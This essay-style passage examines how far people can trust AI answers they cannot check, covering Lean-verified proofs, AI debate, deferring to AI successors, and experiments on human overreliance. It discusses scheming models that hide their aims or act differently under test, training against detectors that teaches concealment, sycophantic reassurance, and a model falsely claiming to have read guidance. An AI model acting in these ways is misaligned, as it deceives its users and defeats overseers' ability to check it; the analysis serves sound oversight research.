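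Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper controls a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, while the matching Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker than the paper's claim. Elsewhere both the estimate and the reasoning behind it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say nobody should trust its argument on the basis of the code. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would be harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for a mathematician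 who borrows a step from the paper.

A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that doing this is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out people matching one short statement to one theorem, but it makes it less likely that the matching can be automated for every paper a model writes.

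Claims about a proof's importance need separate checking too. Scientific American reports that experts who read an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its press release that no one had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

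The largest test of machine-written proofs began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said that some of the results without Lean proofs might have faults.

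OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, correcting the proofs in some of them, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

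Three manuscripts out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody has checked the others or a random sample of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help show how far to trust the model's own judgement. Its claim to have a proof is some evidence that the proof is correct if it reported failure on most of those problems, but very little evidence if it confidently presented thousands of bad proofs that OpenAI then threw out.

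The result that people have confirmed most thoroughly is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. They found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way and needed no new concepts. Alpöge's Lean proof of the full hypothesis has since confirmed the weaker one too, because the full hypothesis implies it, but it doesn't confirm the October argument.

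Other results have had only one kind of confirmation, or none. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) noted the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that this proof had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. If he publishes theorems that depend on it and somebody then finds a mistake, those theorems will need new proofs, just as one sign error invalidated two other manuscripts.

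### Claims that only an expert could check

More than half of OpenAI's main results had no Lean proof in November, and claims in law, medicine or history will rarely have one. An expert can still read the argument, but this can be very slow. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told her husband, Aaronson, that OpenAI's paper on it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state two key properties of one construction, it had to gather them from all over the paper. This theorem has a Lean proof, which limits the damage a misreading could do. But when a theorem has no Lean proof, an expert who reads the paper with help from another of the same company's models isn't checking it fully independently.

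Even a developer's confidence in its model's answers is a weak substitute for expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by specialists. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without experts. After their feedback, it thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the experts had rejected one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about, and that several others were still under review.

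A cheaper substitute is to have a second model review the first one's work. This helps only as far as the reviewer catches the first model's mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are flawed, and the reviewer passes every sound one. If it catches 14 of the flawed ones, about 7% of the arguments it passes are wrong. If it shares the first model's blind spots and catches only six, about 15% are wrong, which is not much better than the original 20%.

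Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes, sometimes for no apparent reason. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, but that was to be expected because one was built on the other. These models are old, but anyone planning to use one model to review another could easily repeat the comparison with that pair first. A better test would give the reviewer real mistakes by the model it is meant to review, such as the withdrawn manuscripts, provided it hasn't already been exposed to accounts of them.

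In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting often failed to pick out the right answer. In mathematics, more attempts can only help, because Lean can identify one valid proof among fourteen bad ones. Law has no equivalent check, so a correct answer among the fifteen is useful only if someone can recognise it.

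### Setting two models against each other

AI researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a judge who doesn't know the answer to a question. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge, who knows less than either copy, decides who won. Developers could also train the models to win. The hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win, because the opponent will expose a lie.

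Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument. At least one step must be wrong. The opponent asks what the first 500 steps are supposed to have established, then says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after about ten rounds only one step remains for the judge to check. A debater with a sound argument can safely go through the same process because every step is correct. This makes lies harder to defend than truths, and debate depends on that difference. Without it, the judge would learn nothing from the verdict, and training the models to win would only make them better at rhetoric.

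The treasurer can work out how accurately she would have to judge a debate. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and she judges correctly 72% of the time, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. An answer she upholds then has a 98% chance of being right, which is just enough for her to skip the accountant. Laypeople might well reach 72% if the opponent does point to the flaw.

But the debate may not expose a wrong answer, because both debaters are copies of one model. If that model has learned a wrong rule about exemptions, neither copy will know what to object to. If the judge therefore upholds 90% of the wrong answers and 72% of the right ones, an answer that survives the debate is right about 94% of the time, slightly less often than before the debate. A debater can also know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step in a long argument, which leaves the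 judge with a denial without a reason.

Questions of strategy and philosophy are harder still, because many arguments about them don't divide into steps. If a model advises the charity to live on grants, its mistake may be that it gave slightly too much weight to each of a dozen true considerations. The opponent could dispute all twelve without finding a clear error for the judge to check. Since models tend to argue more persuasively for what they already believe, debate on such questions may mostly reveal the model's opinion. That is useful if the model has been hiding it, but it doesn't show that the opinion is correct.

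### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

When nothing can substitute for a direct check, people tend to rely on the model's record on other subjects. The treasurer might think that because the model has been right about receipts, payroll and tax, it is probably right about the charity's strategy. People often trust human experts in the same way, and it isn't always a mistake.

AI models raise a particular doubt because their training differs between questions people can check and questions they can't, so accuracy on the first kind may not carry over to the second. When nobody can establish the right answer, developers have to reward answers that people approve of instead. If a foundation ran a yearly competition for essays criticising its plans, and the judges always gave the prize to the most reassuring essay, a model trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them, however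 well it had done in accountancy exams. And if a model can tell when nobody is able to check its answer, its honesty on checkable questions is weaker evidence that it will be honest on the others.

Researchers could test the inference by using very hard questions as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. They would pay experts to establish the answers, keep those answers from the model and its trainers, and train the model only on easier questions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model then scored 98% on questions that take an expert ten minutes to check, 97% on those that take an hour or two, and 96% on those that take a couple of days. This gradual decline would be some reason to expect about 95% on questions that take a month. If the third score were 80% instead, that would be a reason not to guess the score on month-long questions. Even a gradual decline supports predictions only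 about questions whose answers somebody could eventually establish.

Mathematics now offers a natural version of this test. A model can state how likely it thinks an unproved conjecture is, and researchers can score the forecast when a Lean proof appears. The score measures the model's judgement where it had no proof to rely on. Human judgement on such matters is far from perfect. Researchers had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem, was true, until OpenAI announced a disproof in October. Aaronson writes that one of the 722 manuscripts answers a question he helped to pose in 2007, and that most of his colleagues expected the opposite answer. If models beat mathematicians at such guesses, that would be evidence of good judgement without feedback, though only about mathematics.

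### Leaving open-ended work to AI

The inference matters most to people who expect to give AI systems work that nobody can check. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers an extreme case. It defines deferring as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. An aligned system here is one that faithfully pursues what people want from it. The essay assumes that people may have to defer in a hurry because competitors are advancing. It calls this hugely risky and says that buying more time would be much better.

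The essay sets two conditions for deferring to AI systems. The systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly working towards others. They must also do good work on vague, conceptual tasks where feedback is poor or absent, which takes judgement as well as technical skill. The essay suggests aiming for a system that matches the best human experts in safety research, strategy and general good sense, and stays reliable through the equivalent of decades of work. Those experts disagree strongly about what should be done, but the essay suggests that their level is probably still good enough, because experiments can settle some of the disagreements and plentiful AI labour could pursue several approaches at once.

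The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones might be more likely to scheme and would be harder for people to oversee. It argues that even the weaker system would work much faster than people, and that the months humans need to prepare the handover would take up most of the time whichever system they chose. This is its response to the usual argument for waiting, which is that a smarter system would get more done.

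These first systems needn't be perfect. If they can make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves, the improvement could sustain itself, a condition the essay calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The essay states with fair confidence that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily a system could reach it. It tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the systems would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over the dangers. This estimate is a judgement and doesn't include the chance of a bad start.

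Under the proposed strategy, developers first rule out anything that would make behavioural tests badly misleading. They then build tests of ability and alignment, including some that show whether good behaviour carries over to tasks nobody can check. Finally, they improve the systems against those tests, taking care not to train them merely to pass.

Most of the essay assumes that the first part is done, so that the systems aren't scheming, nobody has tampered with their training or hijacked them, and they don't behave differently because they recognise a test. Developers were still struggling with these problems in autumn 2026, so the essay's advice applies only if somebody else solves them. The essay acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. It also assumes that ordinary changes in circumstances are unlikely to make good tests badly misleading, even though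 it expects the real work to differ enormously from the tests. The whole plan depends on that assumption, and one way to examine it would be to run experiments with secretly known answers.

People could also defer to a system only partly, relying on it for some tasks, supervising it on others and keeping the strategic decisions for themselves. The treasurer can do the same on a small scale by asking the model what she has missed about living on grants and leaving the decision to the trustees.

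### Extending trust in small steps

Another proposal is to extend trust in small steps. Developers would begin with an AI that can faithfully do what a top researcher would do in three months. That AI would build and test one that can do six months of such work, which would do the same for one that can do a year's, and so on. Eight doublings lead from three months to 64 years. People couldn't control the last system in the chain, but proponents argue that they could trust it, because each AI would have checked that its successor, only a little more capable than itself, was trustworthy.

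But small losses would add up. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving the AI's good judgement and nothing repaired the damage, the chance of preserving it through all eight would be about 66%. Supporters reply that the AIs would watch for such losses, and could maintain a range of systems that go wrong in different ways and correct each other. The evidence that models share their mistakes weakens this reply. Critics also doubt that several AIs with three months each can judge work that takes one mind six months, because some thinking has to happen in sequence and much is lost when one AI hands its work to another.

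A more basic objection from critics is that if people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, it's unclear how they could train even the first AI to give good ones. One answer is that developers would train it mainly on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over. But this again means inferring skill on uncheckable questions from skill on checkable ones, and the chain of successors doesn't support that inference.

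The two sides also disagree about what to do if the first AI turns out to be scheming. Training a model against a detector could teach it to hide its scheming, so it is safer to discard the model, train another by a different method, and use the detector only to decide which models to keep. Suppose half of all models are schemers, and the detector catches 80% of schemers and never flags an honest model. Out of 100 models, 50 honest ones and ten schemers would pass, so 17% of those that passed would be schemers. But if only one model in 100 were honest, about 20 schemers would pass with it, and 95% of the models that passed would be schemers. Discarding bad models therefore works only if the training methods already produce a fair number of honest ones, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

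## Making people's trust follow the model's record

Finding out how reliable a model is helps only if people act on the result. Suppose two treasurers rely on the same model, which is right 99% of the time on questions about grants. One would stop relying on it if its accuracy fell below 98%, while the other would keep relying on it whatever its accuracy. For now both save money, because skipping a £200 check costs them an average of only £100 in mistakes. Then the company releases an update that is right 90% of the time. The first treasurer goes back to having the accountant check the answers. The second now loses an average of £1,000 per question, five times the price of a check. Her trust was unwarranted even when the model was good, because it never depended on evidence of the model's accuracy.

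*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following an AI's advice when it helps and ignoring it when it doesn't. Someone who can judge the answers can do this by noticing which ones are wrong. The treasurer can't judge them, so she has to rely only on models with a good record on questions like hers. Experiments suggest that people find both methods hard.

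### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people first think of 10p, but the answer is 5p.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People opened the chat for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

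People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. People with access were more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and their confidence wasn't significantly lower when they had received more wrong advice.

The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out this weakness in counting agreement and describes studies that instead count how often people switch from their own earlier answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, and it includes the questions for which people never opened the chat.

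People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found something similar among people using a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less accurate, and people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a course on chatbots would help.

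### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The treasurer can leave the money unspent until she knows more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still withhold judgment when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model that got them wrong almost every time.

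In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results for the average question. The last row is the remainder after the other two.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
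| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Having the AI available therefore made people playing for cash lose more money, about 6 cents per question compared with about half a cent without it. Some of them must have given up answers they would have got right. Another experiment also asked people how sure they were. When the AI was available, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with no money at stake, and from 38 to 74 with money at stake.

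The payments helped a little. People asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

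This design can't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the questions to produce mistakes. When they tried three leading models on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The experiments also don't show whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. With such advice, answering more questions would be sensible.

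Marcoccia and colleagues say that people's behaviour can't be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants had no way to know that. Someone whose chatbot had always been good on films had some reason to believe it about a cartoon turtle. Her mistake was to judge it by its record on films in general, since a model can know a film's plot and cast well but have read nothing about the colours in it.

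### When a bad record makes no difference

People may ignore a record even when they have seen it themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had 490 people try a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave useful advice to half of them and often absurd advice to the rest, telling one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants noticed the difference, rating the good version at 38 and the bad one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

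Everyone then saw AdviceAI's advice on an everyday moral problem, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 when a stranger would pay $300. Both groups saw the same texts, regardless of the chatbot's earlier quality. People's judgements moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot's past performance had no detectable effect on the size of the shift.

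In a further experiment, a recommendation with no reasons persuaded people about as well as one with good reasons, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. This suggests that people weren't simply judging the argument instead of the adviser, though that would be reasonable on a moral question, since a poor adviser can still make a good point. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it seems good enough.

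The result may not carry over to factual questions. When Jones and colleagues told people after each round whether an assistant had been right, its record strongly affected how often it could later talk them out of a correct answer. AdviceAI's users had only their impression of three conversations, on subjects with no correct answers to check against. This suggests that people can use a record if somebody tells them which answers were right, which is encouraging for the treasurer, who couldn't judge the answers herself.

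### Remedies and how well they worked

The best-measured remedy combines payment with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they weren't simply more suspicious of all advice. In the odds formula for persuasion, a participant's acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that it was right by 1.6, compared with 1.1 in the control group.

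They still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for. They answered correctly 45.5% of the time when the chatbot's advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question where they had no chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone and saw smaller gains, so feedback may have caused much of the improvement, but the two experiments used very different questions.

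The treasurer lacks feedback, but she could get some by practising on old cases that an accountant has already settled. If she writes down which of the model's answers she would have relied on before looking at the accountant's answers, she will learn both how often the model makes mistakes and how good she is at spotting them.

**Showing uncertainty.** Developers could mark the parts of an answer that the model is less sure of. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of them. One display gave a score for the whole answer, another gave a score for each step in the reasoning, and the third highlighted individual words. None of them made people more accurate. People with no display got 65.7% of the questions right, and the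 other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%.

Two of the displays had effects a designer wouldn't want. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. When people saw scores for each step, they clicked a link to a source on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, perhaps because examining the scores felt like checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been too confident to be much use. If so, the model's calibration is at fault as well as the display. They also cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

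The result was more hopeful in the group with no display, which accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers but only about half of its wrong ones. That difference is much bigger than in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Links and a search box were on the same page as the question, and many people used them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but making it easy to check answers independently may help more than describing the model's uncertainty.

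General warnings may be even less effective, judging by one trial. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The same notice appears under every answer, so it can't help people tell good answers from bad ones.

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure should deserve more trust when it does answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people making a series of personal finance decisions respond to such a model. Compared with a model that always answered, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less. The researchers' explanation is that experts get tired of comparing each recommendation with their own view, and they get a break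 when the model doesn't answer.

The researchers had the AI withhold its advice at random, and the advice it gave was equally good in both groups. Its silences were unrelated to what it knew, so the experts' extra trust was a response to its manner. All the advice was sound, so the extra trust did them no harm. But a company could use the same effect to make a mediocre model look careful, and people could detect this only from a record of how often the model is right when it answers.

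Users can also commit to an answer before seeing the model's. This lets them see when the model has changed their mind, but it is weak protection by itself. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' persuasion experiments answered first, and models arguing for false answers still persuaded them most of the time. In *The Decision to Verify*, people whose first answer was right did slightly better when the chatbot was wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer without answering first, so neither can show how much answering first helps.

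Thinking about the question first may still be a good habit. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 77 people worked with a model that had been fed plausible false information. The least reliant took care to understand the task, while the most reliant often skipped this and pasted in whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a false claim but accepted it anyway. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), broken links and changes in ChatGPT's answers also made people less confident, but they changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 instances.

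### Who can keep the record

These remedies are a lot of work for one person, and most of them work only if somebody already knows which answers were right. The treasurer therefore needs someone else to keep the model's record, and has to decide whether to trust that person.

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from Hardwig's point that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Koskinen defends the view that this is acceptable because the colleagues can take responsibility for what they do. They document their methods so that others can check them later, reviewers examine the results, and anyone who cheats has betrayed the others and can expect blame. Like Pritchard, she separates trust from mere reliance: someone who merely relies on a thing can be disappointed by it but not betrayed.

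Scientific instruments fit into this arrangement because somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems don't fit, because their computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the developers. She gives the example of a small printed patch that makes image-recognition programs label almost any scene as a toaster. Its designers had a theory about why it worked, but nobody was entirely sure. No one can take full, informed responsibility for the results of a system that no one fully understands.

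Other philosophers reply that scientists may rely on an opaque program if tests, past successes and expert knowledge show that it is reliable. Koskinen agrees that this is how scientists use such programs, but she objects that their account leaves out responsibility and so doesn't explain what has replaced the trust between people.

Part of the answer may be that people can take responsibility for a model's record even if they can't explain how the model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Someone who tests a model may not know why it got a question wrong, but she can still be responsible for choosing the questions fairly, marking them correctly and publishing the failures. The treasurer then trusts the tester, who has a reputation to lose. Koskinen's worry partly remains, because a tester can vouch only for questions similar to those she used,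 whereas an engineer who understands a bridge can predict how it will behave under an untried load.

Developers are the obvious people to keep the record because they can run more tests than anyone else and they see each model before the public does. But they choose what to publish, and may give only ratios, which the treasurer can't compare with her 2% limit.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic accepts that some dependence on AI is healthy. People already depend on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check. Anthropic says such dependence on AI is appropriate if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to how reliable it is, and it wants Claude to help bring this about. That is a good standard, but it describes only what the company wants. Claude can help by admitting doubt and pointing to guidance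 the user can read. It can't supply the evidence of its own reliability, because a user who accepted its account would again be taking its word.

Outside evaluators have less reason to make a model look good, but they often have little time, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, or are studying a different question, as METR was with Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis doesn't test models on British charities. LITRG's test of the government's tax chatbot is the closest to what the treasurer needs, but it used a small sample.

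An evaluator based inside the company could watch a model's training and test the model for months. She would depend on the company for access, so the arrangement is most useful if she can publish bad results without its permission. A law requiring audits would make access depend less on the company's goodwill, and could set penalties for giving false figures. The treasurer would benefit only if the audit covered accuracy. An auditor could correctly confirm that a company had followed its plan for preventing catastrophes and not know how often its model is wrong about grants.

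The best record-keeper for the treasurer is probably a body that knows charity tax and loses something when it is wrong, such as an insurer. Suppose an insurer charged £150 to cover a £10,000 loss from relying on a named version of a model. It would lose money unless the model was wrong less than 1.5% of the time on the questions covered, so the price would be evidence of the model's accuracy. The treasurer could also buy the policy, which costs less than the accountant, but it would compensate the charity for a mistake without preventing one.

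### When to stop relying on a model

Before a charity starts relying on a model, it should decide what would make it stop, while no deadline is close and no persuasive answer is on the screen. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and it assumes that an umbrella body does the testing for its members.

The body first needs a private set of questions, typical of those its members ask, with answers that accountants have established. A set of 149 would again cost £29,800, but the body could reuse it on each new version of the model for little more than the cost of marking. It should retest whenever the developer announces an update, and perhaps monthly as well, since a company can change a model or its instructions without telling anyone. It would have to replace questions when the law changes, and others from time to time in case they have ended up in a model's training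 data.

The body then needs to decide how many mistakes should end unchecked use. The treasurer's 2% limit is about three mistakes in 149, so suppose the body tells members to resume checking if a new version makes four or more. If the mistakes are unrelated, a model that is wrong 1% of the time would fail this test by bad luck about 6% of the time, and one that is wrong 5% of the time would fail it about 94% of the time. A model that is wrong 3% of the time would pass about a third of the time, but this matters less because relying on it costs only £100 more per question than checking. Passing this test is weaker evidence than the 149 clean checks that would justify relying on an unfamiliar model. The test therefore makes sense only for an update to a model that members already trust, and a completely new model should have to pass the 149 clean checks.

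Some mistakes should count for more than one wrong answer in 149. If the model applies a repealed exemption, it will probably do so for every charity that asks, so members should stop relying on it for that subject at once, even if its overall score is fine. A false claim about its own work, such as claiming to have read guidance it never opened, is a reason to stop relying on it for other subjects too, because such a claim casts doubt on answers to questions the test doesn't cover.

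Members also have to be able to afford to stop relying on the model's unchecked answers. A charity that asks a model 40 questions a year would need £8,000 to send them all to an accountant. If it has already spent that money elsewhere, it will be tempted to find reasons to ignore a bad result. It could keep part of the savings in reserve, or agree in advance which questions to check first and which decisions to postpone.

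Finally, somebody has to remain able to check. Shaw and Nave cite evidence that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at the procedure without it. The same could happen to accountants if charities stop asking them about grants. With fewer experts left to correct the model, checking could cost more, and the treasurer would then accept a worse model under the rule for skipping checks. If the remaining experts charged £500 instead of £200, she would rely on any model that was right more than 95% of the time.

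Charities can prevent some of this by paying for a few checks they don't strictly need. If they sent a randomly chosen one in twenty answers to an accountant, each question would cost £10 more on average. The accountant should work out his own answer before he sees the model's, or he may accept its mistakes as readily as the people in these experiments did.
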